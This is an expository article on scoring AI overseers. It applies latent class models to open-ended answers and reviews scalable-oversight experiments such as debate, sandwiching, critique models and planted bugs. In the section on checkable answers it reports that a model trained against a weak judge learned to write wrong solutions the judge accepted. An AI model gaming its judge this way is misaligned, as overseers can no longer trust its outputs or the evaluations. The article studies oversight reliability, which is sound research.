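# Scoring AI overseers on open-ended answers: what can stand in for right-or-wrong truth in latent class models

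## What does latent class scoring assume about truth, and where do open-ended answers break it?

Latent class models are statistical models that assume every item belongs to one of a few groups that nobody observes directly. Their best-known use is in medicine, where laboratories have to compare a new diagnostic test with existing ones, and even the best of these is often wrong about some patients. A latent class model treats each patient's true condition as unobserved and infers each test's error rates from how several imperfect tests agree and disagree. The statisticians Dawid and Skene gave the idea its classic form for human raters in 1979.

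AI developers now have the same problem as the laboratory, because people and models check what AI systems produce and somebody has to find out how good those checkers are. Here, an overseer is the person or model whose judgments of AI output are being tested. Overseers are usually compared with an expert's answer, which medical statisticians would call a reference standard, meaning the best benchmark available. In *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) reserve "gold standard" for a benchmark that never errs. Experts judging long AI answers rarely come close to that, so latent class models are attractive because they don't need a gold standard. But they do need every answer to fall into a class, normally "right" or "wrong", and a lot of what AI systems write doesn't fit such classes.

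### Three raters and 200 answers

Suppose an AI system answers 200 questions. An overseer accepts or rejects each answer, and so do two experts, A and B, working separately. None of the three is always right. An invented set of results:

| Overseer | Expert A | Expert B | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| accept | accept | accept | 74 |
| accept | accept | reject | 20 |
| accept | reject | accept | 11 |
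| accept | reject | reject | 15 |
| reject | accept | accept | 10 |
| reject | accept | reject | 8 |
| reject | reject | accept | 13 |
| reject | reject | reject | 49 |

A rater's sensitivity is the probability that it accepts a right answer, and its specificity is the probability that it rejects a wrong one. The Youden index, J, is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is zero for a rater who guesses and one for a perfect rater. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing AI judges by J, or by a rescaled version of it, because neither sensitivity nor specificity depends on the share of answers that are right. Plain accuracy does depend on that share, so a judge that accepts everything scores 92% when 92% of answers are acceptable.

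The simplest way to score the overseer is to treat one expert as the truth. The overseer accepts 94 of the 112 answers that expert A accepts and rejects 62 of the 88 that A rejects, which gives a J of about 0.54. Scored against expert B, its J is about 0.41. Both figures are too low if the experts' errors are independent of the overseer's, because the overseer loses credit whenever it is right and the expert is wrong.

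The two-class model takes neither expert as the truth. Write π for the share of answers that are really right, a₁, a₂ and a₃ for the three raters' sensitivities, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ for the probabilities that they accept a wrong answer (one minus specificity). The model's central assumption is conditional independence: once the truth about an answer is fixed, one rater's verdict tells nothing about another's. The chance that all three accept an answer is then

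P(all accept) = π·a₁·a₂·a₃ + (1 − π)·b₁·b₂·b₃.

The formula for any other row of the table has 1 − a in place of a and 1 − b in place of b for each rater who rejects. The eight row counts must add up to 200, so only seven can vary freely. There are also seven unknowns, π and two error rates for each rater.

Matching counts do not guarantee a solution, but here one can be written down, and it makes clear where the information comes from. Under conditional independence, two raters agree more often than chance only because both are tracking the truth. Let p₁ be rater 1's acceptance rate, and let c₁₂ be the rate at which raters 1 and 2 both accept, minus p₁·p₂. A little algebra gives

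c₁₂ = π(1 − π)·J₁·J₂.

Three raters supply three such equations. Multiplying two of them and dividing by the third isolates one rater:

c₁₂·c₁₃ / c₂₃ = π(1 − π)·J₁².

That fixes every J, up to the unknown π. The three-way pattern supplies the rest. If T is the average of the product of the three raters' deviations from their own acceptance rates, then

T / √(c₁₂·c₁₃·c₂₃) = (1 − 2π) / √(π(1 − π)),

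which can be solved for π. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, derived closed forms of this kind because they distrusted the usual black-box fitting. (Two of their formulas have slips in print; the versions above follow directly from the model.) On the invented table the equations give π ≈ 0.57. The overseer comes out with a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.79 and a J of about 0.68, well above either score against a single expert. The two experts come out at about 0.80 and 0.60.

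A mirror-image solution, in which 43% of the answers are right and all three raters are worse than guessing, fits equally well. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, rule out this solution in the standard way, by requiring J to be positive.

The method fails with only the overseer and one expert, because two raters produce four patterns and so three free numbers, against five unknowns. The single equation for c₁₂ contains only the product of the two Js, so an excellent overseer paired with a mediocre expert can give the same result as the reverse. Hui and Walter, in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, solved this by applying both tests to two populations with different rates of disease. That gives six free numbers and, if each test keeps the same error rates in both populations, six unknowns. For overseers,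 the two populations might be an easy and a hard set of questions, but an overseer's error rates would probably differ between them. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, stress that a test's accuracy depends on the population as well as the test, and add that the two-population design can perform very poorly when the two rates of disease are close.

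### From the acceptance rate to the share that is right

Once an overseer's error rates are available, they can also correct what the overseer reports about the AI system. The overseer accepts right answers at a rate equal to its sensitivity and wrong ones at a rate of one minus its specificity, so the expected acceptance rate p is

p = sensitivity·π + (1 − specificity)·(1 − π) = J·π + (1 − specificity).

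Solving for π gives

π = (p + specificity − 1) / J.

*Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) sets out this adjustment, known as the Rogan–Gladen correction. If an overseer with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.8 accepts 60% of the answers, the share that is correct is (0.6 + 0.8 − 1)/0.7 = 0.4/0.7, or about 57%.

The correction here is only three points, but its size and sign depend on the AI system under test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out where the sign changes. With these error rates, the overseer overrates any system that is right less than two thirds of the time and underrates any system that is right more often. It also shrinks the differences between systems. As Collot and colleagues point out, J is the slope of the line from true share to accepted share, so a real gap of ten points between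 two systems shows up as seven.

The formula can also give impossible results. If the same overseer accepted only 15% of answers, the corrected share would be minus 7%. Lewis and Torgerson take such a result as proof that the error rates are wrong for the population at hand, but chance could also produce it in a small sample. The later discussion of calibration covers where to get trustworthy error rates and how much uncertainty they bring.

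### When the raters share their mistakes

Everything so far assumes conditional independence, which a shared mistake violates. Suppose the overseer and expert A both accept wrong answers written in a confident tone. They will agree more often than the truth alone would make them, and because the model attributes all their agreement to the truth, it will overestimate how accurate they both are.

Pepe and Janes showed this with three hearing tests on 666 subjects whose true hearing status was known. The tests' errors were positively dependent. The two-class model estimated the prevalence of impairment at 54%, when it was 42%, and overestimated the accuracy of all three tests. It gave any subject with two or more positive results at least a 78% probability of impairment. But diagnosing impairment from two or more positive results wrongly flagged 42% of the unimpaired subjects and missed 30%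 of the impaired ones.

With three raters, nobody could detect the problem from the verdicts alone. The model has seven unknowns and the verdicts supply seven free numbers, which leaves none to test the model. Egami and Shin (2026) calculate in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* that a fourth rater leaves six spare numbers for a check. Even this check is limited, because statisticians have built many latent class models that allow some dependence between raters, and Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that different versions can fit the same data well while giving different sensitivities and specificities.

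AI raters are especially prone to shared errors. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) attributes this to the training text, benchmarks, synthetic data and alignment methods that language models share, and to the distillation of some models from others. The paper shows that if the errors may depend on each other in any way, one can learn nothing about π, the share of right answers, from a panel's verdicts alone. Every value of π fits the data perfectly if right and wrong answers are assumed to draw the same distribution of verdicts. Adding the mild condition that right answers draw at least as many acceptances as wrong ones does not help, because equal distributions satisfy it. Narrowing the range of π requires outside information, such as a lower limit on some model's sensitivity based on checked examples.

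That is a worst case, but Zhang and Martinez measured an actual one. They had seven open-weight models judge 250 AI responses to reasoning questions, ten times under each of three prompts, and compared the 52,500 judgments with human labels. On the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong responses, ten repeated judgments carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A latent class model that assumed independence underestimated the judges' total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, and its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate never contained the value computed from the human labels. Repeated judgments from one model are about as dependent as a panel's ratings can be, so these figures are weak evidence about a panel of an overseer and two human experts. They do rule out asking one model three times as an easy substitute for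 three raters. Zhang and Martinez's remedy, an extra parameter for the correlation, raised the coverage of those intervals to 90% on the balanced half, but it requires at least five ratings per item instead of three.

Egami and Shin prefer preventing dependence between raters' errors to modeling it. They advise choosing raters whose mistakes have different causes, such as models from different families plus human raters who cannot see the models' verdicts. They also let error rates vary with measured features of the item, such as its length or difficulty. Raters' errors can then be correlated as long as those features explain the correlation, though whether they do is a judgment call.

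### Verdicts on free text and answers in free text

"Open-ended" can describe two different situations. In one, the AI system writes a free-form answer and the overseer accepts or rejects it, as the judges did in Zhang and Martinez's experiment and the three raters did with their 200 answers. Each verdict is still either accept or reject, so all the equations above can be written down, and the only difficulty is that the truth behind the verdicts is hard to categorise.

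In the other, the overseer's responses are free text as well. A doctor reads two AI systems' arguments about a case and writes a diagnosis in her own words, or a reviewer reads a proof and describes the step that fails. There is no table of eight patterns for these responses, since two reviewers might each write forty words about the same gap in the same proof and use almost none of the same words.

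The right-or-wrong assumption can fail in four ways, and the two situations are not equally exposed to them.

The possible answers may be impossible to list. This is mainly a problem when the overseer writes its own answers, because a latent class model needs a fixed set of classes before estimation, and a question like "what is the weakest point of this argument?" has no fixed set of replies.

An open-ended question may have several right answers. A programming task has many correct solutions, and a question about the causes of a war has more than one defensible answer. Disagreement is then not evidence of error. If two experts write different correct answers, a model that assumes a single truth has to mark at least one of them down. The same problem can affect right-or-wrong verdicts, when an expert with one solution in mind rejects another that is just as good.

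An answer may also be partly right. A summary may get four facts right and a fifth wrong, or a proof may have a sound idea and a repairable gap. Raters can still accept or reject such answers, but sensitivity is no longer a single number, because raters accept a nearly perfect answer more readily than a barely passable one. Medicine has the same difficulty with mild and severe disease. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, a simulation study from 2024, lists dependence on severity as a common reason why conditional independence fails, since all the tests tend to detect severe cases and miss mild ones. Partly right answers therefore blur the classes and also make raters' verdicts correlated within each class, which the model rules out. A later section covers the resulting bias.

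Finally, whether an answer is right may depend on the standard applied. One expert accepts a medical answer because nothing in it is false, while another rejects it because it leaves out a warning. Neither has made a mistake, but they are applying different standards, so there is no single hidden truth for the model to recover. Pepe and Janes raise this problem for latent class analysis in general, arguing that if nobody has defined the disease, the "accuracy" of a test for it is not well defined either. In the published version of their paper, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), they ask for a clear clinical definition before anyone trusts the estimates. Lee and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that human raters do not disagree, or that some agreed procedure has already settled their disagreements. That is reasonable for a paper on a different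 question, but for open-ended answers it leaves out much of the difficulty.

### The table of error rates that nobody can fill

One natural response is to keep the latent class model and add classes, which Dawid and Skene's version allows. It gives each rater a table of the probabilities of answering *a* when the truth is *b*. Sensitivity and specificity are the two-by-two case.

With K possible answers, each rater's table has K(K − 1) free error rates, which is 2 for two answers, 90 for ten and 9,900 for a hundred. Estimating one entry near one half to within ten percentage points takes about a hundred items whose truth is *b*, so a hundred possible truths would need about 10,000 items, even if an oracle revealed the truth about each. In *Optimizing Open-Ended Crowdsourcing*, Parameswaran, Das Sarma and Venkataraman (2016) name this as one of the basic obstacles to analysing free-form work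 by paid online workers, because covering every pair (*a*, *b*) adequately would take far too many tasks.

Without an oracle, the raters must also be able to tell the classes apart. In *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008), Allman, Matias and Rhodes apply Kruskal's theorem on three-way tables to latent class models, which gives a sufficient condition. Each rater has a rank, roughly the number of classes its responses can distinguish, which cannot exceed the number of different responses it can give. If three raters' ranks add up to at least 2K + 2, where K is the number of classes, the error rates can be recovered, apart from the labelling of the classes. Accept-or-reject raters have ranks of at most two, so three of them can reach the total of six required for two classes but not the eight required for three. As Egami and Shin note,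 more classes need raters with richer responses, and someone then has to match every recovered class to a meaning.

The approach fails when the set of possible answers is unlimited. A sample of 200 items contains at most 200 different truths. Every other row of the table is empty and can't be filled in, because nothing in the model connects an unseen truth to the seen ones. In practice, each question also has its own answers. "Copper sulfate" may be the truth for item 12 and not a candidate for item 13, so most rows hold only one item, which is too few to estimate a probability.

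Estimation is possible only if items can share error rates, which requires putting answers into broader categories, for instance by treating all wrong answers as the same. But someone or something then has to judge whether each written answer matches the truth, and that judge will also make mistakes.

### Projecting, decomposing, comparing

Crowdsourcing splits work into small tasks for many online workers. Most theory about it dealt with what Parameswaran and colleagues call boolean crowdsourcing, where the answers come from a small fixed set. They wanted to handle transcripts, outlines of objects in photographs, and sortings of pictures into groups. They knew of no work that applied EM, the standard algorithm for fitting latent class models, to tasks like these. They describe three ways to handle the problem, and the substitutes for truth used in scoring AI overseers are largely similar.

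One approach is to project the answer onto a few choices. Their example is counting the people or cells in a picture. Workers in their experiments made no mistakes below about 20 objects, but above that the errors grew faster than the count. So the researchers recorded any high count only as "20 or more", then split the picture and asked again about the pieces. This reached 93% accuracy on a standard set of photographs of people. Projection makes the ordinary equations usable again, but it discards information, and the researchers remark that it "begs the question" why one did not ask the simpler question in the first place. Many designers of oversight experiments have asked the simpler question, by turning open problems into multiple choice.

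Another option is to decompose the answer into many yes-or-no questions. A transcript becomes a string of words, each correct or not, and an outline becomes a set of pixels, each inside or outside. A rubric, which is a list of checks for a single answer, is a modern version of this. Decomposition keeps much more of the answer than projection does, but the pieces are not independent. If a worker's box contains one pixel, it very probably contains the next one too. A latent class model that treats the pixels as separate evidence makes the same mistake as one that treats ten runs of one language model as ten raters. With transcripts, one must also first work out which words in one worker's version correspond to which words in another's.

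The last approach is to leave the answers whole and compare them. It draws a point for each worker's answer, connects similar answers, and finds the largest cluster, which may be the consensus. This suits questions with several right answers. When workers sorted pictures of coloured shapes, some went by colour and others by shape. Two sortings counted as consistent if, for any group from one and any group from the other, one contained the other or they had no pictures in common. This allowed for coarse and fine versions of the same idea, and the colour-sorters and shape-sorters fell into separate clusters. Together with the study's other techniques, this approach gave up to three times the recall, and 1.9 times the accuracy, of methods built on yes-or-no comparisons of pairs, for the same money.

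Comparing answers discards nothing at the outset, but the result depends heavily on the measure of similarity, which Parameswaran and colleagues admit is ad hoc and has to be chosen afresh for each problem. Even for short mathematical answers, a simple rule can fall short. Zhang and Martinez used a benchmark whose creators tried a standard rule-based checker on its easier half, where exactly half of the responses are correct and random guessing would score 50%. The checker scored about 67%, mostly because it failed to recognise correct answers written in a different algebraic form.

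Researchers have since added a fourth substitute, which places each answer on a continuous scale of quality. This leaves the text whole but drops the classes.

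## How have oversight experiments made open-ended tasks scorable?

An oversight protocol is the procedure by which an overseer reaches a judgment, such as reading an AI-written critique or watching two AI systems debate. To test whether a protocol helps, researchers need a way to tell when the overseer is right. Early experiments used multiple-choice questions with known answers. Later ones let the AI system write freely, mostly on tasks where a program can check the result, or planted an error and tested whether anyone found it. A few rely on experts to grade free text, but those experts often disagree.

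### Questions that come with their answers

Much of this work goes back to a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers pick a task at which an AI model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts judge the result at the end. Cotra's example was medical advice, where a clinician would have to score every answer.

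*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a simplified version that used an answer key instead of experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and from QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words. A five-minute limit kept them from reading a whole story. Each participant answered 100 questions alone and another 100 while chatting with a language model. On MMLU, participants averaged 57% accuracy alone and 75% with the model, which scored at most 66% by itself. On QuALITY, the three figures were 49%, 77% and 67%.

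The human figures come from only four people per task. The researchers had hired five, but dropped one from each group for doing too well unaided (84% and 89%), since sandwiching needs people who lack the expertise. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question, which no real overseer would see. Still, every remaining participant scored above 71% with the model's help, so the gain does not depend on one or two people.

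In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) replaced the human judges with language models and used 128 questions from each of nine tasks. They compared debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers, with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Where a dataset offered more than two answers, they kept the correct one and a random wrong one. Debate beat consultancy on every task. Compared with having the judge answer alone, debate helped when the debaters could quote an article hidden from the judge, and otherwise helped little or not at all.

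*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) modelled its debates on this format, and *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) ran its demonstration on 100 questions with right and wrong answers, while noting that quality ratings could replace the right and wrong labels. Carro, Mester and colleagues were still using the format in late 2026. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known developments in science and technology, and collected 507 decisions from human judges over five experiments. Reading a debate raised the share of judges who chose the true statement from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy did not improve their accuracy (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

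### What the list of options changes

An overseer with a list in front of it need only recognise the right answer, and can guess if that fails. Suppose it knows the answer with probability k and otherwise picks blindly among m options. Its accuracy is then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/m.

If participants in Bowman and colleagues' MMLU experiment guessed at random among the four options whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew 43% of the answers alone and 67% with the model, a gain of 24 points compared with 18 points in accuracy.

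But people rarely guess blindly. Some of these participants asked the model about each option as a separate true-or-false question, restarting the chat each time, to check its answers for contradictions. This is a sensible way to use an unreliable assistant, but it only works when the question comes with answer options.

The options can also give the answer away. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to pick the right option without ever seeing the question:

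| Benchmark | Accuracy by chance | Accuracy from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% |

MMLU-Pro was meant to be harder than MMLU, but a language model wrote many of its extra wrong options, and these seem easy to tell from the real answer. The figures show what a model can learn from the options when it is trained on them. A person could hardly learn the same patterns from answering a hundred questions, though a language model acting as judge might have picked some up in training.

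Chandak and colleagues then compared the two formats by having a language model answer the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems, once with options and once without. A rule-based program checked the free-form answers. The researchers used Scott's pi (unrelated to the π in the earlier formulas) to measure how well other scoring methods agreed with this check. Scott's pi is zero for chance agreement and one for perfect agreement. Multiple-choice scoring reached only 0.26, and in 85% of the disagreements, the model chose the right option but gave a wrong free-form answer. When a language model compared the free-form answers with reference answers, agreement was 0.97.

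A stricter format required the model to accept the right option and reject every wrong one, each shown separately. Accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% from free-form scoring, but pi was only 0.43. A scoring format can therefore get the average about right but give credit on the wrong questions. This matters for latent class models because they work from the pattern of verdicts on individual items.

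On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, removing the answer options cut accuracy by more than 20% across models, and the best model scored 60%. The ranking of models also changed, which is more worrying for anyone choosing between overseers because a uniform drop would not affect the choice. However, the experiment tested models answering questions, not overseers judging answers, so we can only guess how large the distortion would be for overseers.

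It also covered only questions that still made sense without their answer options. Human annotators removed any that were too vague or had several right answers. This eliminated more than half the questions and left a higher proportion of science and mathematics among the rest. The measured gap therefore comes from short questions with a single answer, which are about the least open-ended kind of free-form question.

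The choice of wrong options can change an overseer's score even when its ability stays the same. An overseer might be able to rule out two of three wrong options but not tell the third from the truth. With all four options on show, it scores 50%. With the truth and one random wrong option, the setup in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 debates, it scores 83%, because the hard option is missing two times in three. If the experimenter always keeps the hard option, the score returns to 50%.

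A tempting wrong option can push accuracy below chance. Under the guessing formula, Carro and colleagues' judges had a k of minus 17% before the debate. Sampling error may explain part of that, but the researchers had written each false statement to follow from a broader false belief and arranged for about half the judges to start with that belief. A tempting option also leads many raters to make the same error, which violates conditional independence.

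### Why researchers keep the options

The strongest argument for restriction is that the two-class model then applies as written, and even gets simpler. Put two options in random order and suppose that no rater favours a position. The option shown first is then right half the time, so π is known to be one half. Sensitivity and specificity both equal plain accuracy, which makes J twice the accuracy minus one. If choosing the option shown first counts as accepting, the earlier equations reduce to

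c₁₂ = J₁·J₂/4 and J₁² = 4·c₁₂·c₁₃/c₂₃.

The answer key can be one of the three raters, so an experimenter who doubts the key can still score two overseers, as long as the key's errors are independent of the overseers' errors.

There are also practical reasons to use multiple choice. Assigned-side debate needs two sides, which a pair of options provides. Multiple choice is hard to game, whereas a vague or hedging free-form answer might fool its grader. Chandak and colleagues did not test for such gaming, so they suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside free-form ones.

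### Free answers that a program can check

In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, the AI system writes its own answer and the overseer accepts or rejects it. Most of these experiments use tasks with a checkable result.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with rewards from a weaker model acting as judge. A solution counted as right if its final answer matched a reference. When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When a critic first argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. Training on the reference answers themselves reached 77.3%. The judge was instructed to rule on the final answer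 and ignore the reasoning, so a solution with bad reasoning still counted as right if its final answer was correct.

The researchers scored the judge by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which in the notation used here is

MCC = J·√(π(1 − π) / (p(1 − p))),

where p is the judge's acceptance rate. Unlike J, it shifts with the share of right answers. A judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.8 would score 0.70 when half the solutions are right and 0.56 when nine in ten are, so the measure is safest for comparing protocols at similar accuracy.

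Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used 976 programming problems checked by test cases and 120 visual puzzles whose answers had to match a hidden grid exactly. They paired five stronger models with weaker judges. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weighs right and wrong answers equally, and made no difference in the other two. Most of the gain came from judges endorsing fewer wrong answers. The researchers chose code and puzzles so they could check the verdicts, and they treat it as a hypothesis that the results extend to fuzzier tasks.

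When no program can check an answer, researchers have split it into pieces that people can label. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied fact-checking of responses by Google's Gemini. They scored 1,918 sentences instead of whole responses, because trustworthy labels were easier to collect for sentences. The 475 crowdworkers could choose verdicts such as "unsupported" and "disputed", but the analysis merged these with "inaccurate" and compared the result with labels from more careful human raters. Majority votes matched these labels 80.6% of the time, and an AI fact-checker matched them 87.7% of the time. Sending only the AI's least confident cases to people raised accuracy to 89.3%, or 91.3% if those people also saw evidence that the AI had found. The labels are clean, but they can't show when a response made up of accurate sentences misleads by what it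 leaves out.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, reviewed more than forty benchmarks for tasks relevant to oversight, such as spotting deception or unsafe plans, and kept eight, with 3,957 items. They required labels that were at least 90% accurate, though a perfect overseer might still score only 90% on a dataset that just met this standard. Common reasons for excluding benchmarks were unvalidated AI judges and answer formats that did not fit. The majority vote of three raters, from a pool of 416, was right on 62.5% of items, compared with 65.3% for the model. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have scored 78.0%.

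One form of AI help in this study turned the task back into multiple choice by showing raters up to three candidate answers from a model, in random order. On items that the model got wrong by itself, raters' accuracy was 20.6% with the candidates and 36.7% without them. In one dataset, when the model's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one 11% of the time. Recognising an answer is apparently no easier than producing one when a capable model has written the wrong options and a rationale for each, though it may be easier in other cases.

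### Planting an error and looking for it

Researchers can also put an error into an answer, so that they know at least one thing that is wrong with it. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, did this at OpenAI to test CriticGPT, a language model trained to write critiques of code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's Python programs and described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The researchers also asked them to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Contractors then rated critiques from 1 to 7 on whether they pointed out the described bug, without knowing who had written each one. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers took a median of about fifty minutes per program.

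The rating is an equivalence judgment, a decision about whether two differently worded texts say the same thing. For example, one text might say that a path check "can be bypassed" and the other that it "trusts the start of the string". The matcher, the person or system that decides whether these are the same bug, is a contractor here, and the middle of the rating scale is labelled "I'm unsure". Even when the program's error is known because it was planted, the matcher still has to judge whether a critique identifies it.

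A written description of the bug makes critiques easier to judge. Contractors agreed more often about whether a critique mentioned the described bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, especially for ordinary poor answers with no bug description.

Planting bugs also measures only one kind of error: how often a critic misses a known bug. It does not measure whether the critic's other complaints are correct. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch the known bug but also more likely to include invented ones. Scoring the extra claims requires knowing which of them are real, and nobody has a full list of the bugs because ChatGPT's program may have had some before anyone planted one.

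Such unlabelled problems are common. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that an annotator had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, human reviewers who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating 6% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged and comes from reviewers who had seen its critique. Either rate is high enough to make an untouched answer a poor stand-in for a correct one.

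The planted bugs were also more severe and harder for people to find than the natural bugs in a second test set, which came from ordinary ChatGPT answers. But the second set contains only bugs that somebody had already caught, so it is biased toward bugs that are easier to find.

Finding bugs doesn't guarantee better verdicts either. In another experiment, contractors had twenty minutes to decide which of two programs for a hard competition problem had passed its tests and which had failed. AI critiques did not significantly help them. The problems were harder and the critic was an early version, so this doesn't overturn the main result, but the rate at which a critic mentions planted bugs clearly doesn't measure the accuracy of the overseer who reads its critiques.

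*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) has an overseer first say whether a solution is flawed and then describe the flaw, and scores the two answers separately. A language model decides whether the description matches an expert's. The five datasets contain long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, code and the constructed language Lojban, some with planted errors and some with errors that models made unprompted. On 191 graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as the leading models at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but clearly worse at describing the flaw.

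Human experts show the same gap. Programmers judging explanations of code were right about whether an explanation was sound 92% of the time, but they named the same error as the reference in only 60% of the flawed cases. That rate fell to 26% for explanations that reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning. Recchia and colleagues suspect that ambiguity is part of the problem. The scoring treated one annotator's description of the error as the truth even when several were available, so a programmer who found a different real error could be marked wrong.

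### When experts supply the truth

The medical part of *FindTheFlaws* shows how uncertain expert grading can be. Two clinicians worked through each of 319 exam questions, chosen because a GPT-4 model got 80% of them wrong, and commented on the model's long answers. They reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. Neither clinician reached the official answer on 97 questions, which the researchers set aside as unreliable.

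On the remaining 222, a single clinician, scored as an overseer, had a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.44, which gives a J of 0.36. The clinician named the same problem as the reference in 34% of the flawed answers tested. Expectations may also have affected the clinicians' judgments. Partway through, the researchers told the clinicians that the model usually got these questions wrong. One clinician's agreement with the model then fell from 69% to 58%, while the others' hardly changed.

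For law, surgery and Lojban, at least two experts checked every sentence of 452 AI-written arguments. If only one expert objected to a sentence, the researchers labelled it ambiguous and left it out of the scoring. That removed 890 of 4,843 sentences, or 18%. The remaining labels are more trustworthy, but overseers are scored only on sentences where the experts agreed, which are probably the easier ones.

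*EduPanel* (2026) combines expert grading with planted errors. Twelve experts scored 12 teaching videos on ten dimensions, first without AI help and then after seeing an AI judge's scores, some of which the researchers had moved by at least two points. Each planted error is a changed score, so nobody has to decide whether an expert's description of an error matches the planted one. The unchanged scores show how often experts raise false alarms. A researcher set the scores treated as truth after reading the experts' initial ratings, their discussion and the AI's comments. Because this researcher could have accepted an AI mistake as truth, the study also compares scores with the average of the initial ratings, excluding the highest and lowest.

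## What goes wrong when a right-or-wrong model is fitted to partly right answers?

Oversight experiments often collect graded judgments and then reduce them to two categories, as Jain and colleagues did with their fact-checkers' verdicts. Raters who may only accept or reject an answer have to do the same in their heads. The two-class model then assumes there are only two kinds of answer. If there are really three, its estimates are biased, and the verdicts of three raters aren't enough to detect the bias.

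### Three kinds of answer, two classes

Suppose that 40% of an AI system's answers are wrong, 20% are partly right and 40% are right. Three equally good raters accept these answers with probability 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 respectively, and their verdicts are independent once the kind of answer is fixed. The probabilities of two of the eight possible patterns are:

| Verdicts | From wrong answers | From partly right answers | From right answers | Total |
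|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three accept | 0.0004 | 0.0250 | 0.2916 | 0.317 |
| Raters 1 and 2 accept, rater 3 rejects | 0.0036 | 0.0250 | 0.0324 | 0.061 |

The other six follow by symmetry. All three reject with probability 0.317, and each remaining split has probability 0.061.

The closed-form solution for three raters now gives the two-class estimates. Each rater accepts half the answers, and any two raters both accept 37.8% of them, so c₁₂ = 0.378 − 0.25 = 0.128. Acceptances and rejections mirror each other, so T is zero and the estimated share of right answers, π, is one half. Then π(1 − π)·J² = 0.128 gives J² = 0.512 and J ≈ 0.716, with sensitivity and specificity both equal to 0.858. These values reproduce the table:

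½·(0.858³ + 0.142³) ≈ 0.317 and ½·(0.858²·0.142 + 0.142²·0.858) ≈ 0.061.

With unrounded values the match is exact. A goodness-of-fit test measures the gap between predicted and observed counts, and here there is no gap. A larger sample would not create one, because the model has seven unknowns to match seven free numbers. It can reproduce even the random noise in a sample, as long as the solution stays between zero and one.

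The raters' true error rates depend on what one does with the partly right answers:

| | Share right | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly right counts as wrong | 0.40 | 0.900 | 0.767 | 0.667 |
| Partly right counts as right | 0.60 | 0.767 | 0.900 | 0.667 |
| Two-class model | 0.50 | 0.858 | 0.858 | 0.716 |

The model's figures don't match a rule that counts half of the partly right answers as right, although they look like such a compromise. Under that rule, the raters would accept 82% of the "right" answers and have a J of only 0.64, which is further from the model's estimate than the J under either of the other two rules.

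The estimate is too high because the model in effect classifies partly right answers as right or wrong according to the verdicts they happened to receive. When two raters accept an answer and one rejects it, the fitted model puts the probability that the answer is right at 86%, and so treats the third rater as probably mistaken. In fact, 53% of such answers are right, 41% are partly right and 6% are wrong. On the partly right ones, each rater was equally likely to accept or reject, so the model credits two raters with accuracy when they agreed only by chance.

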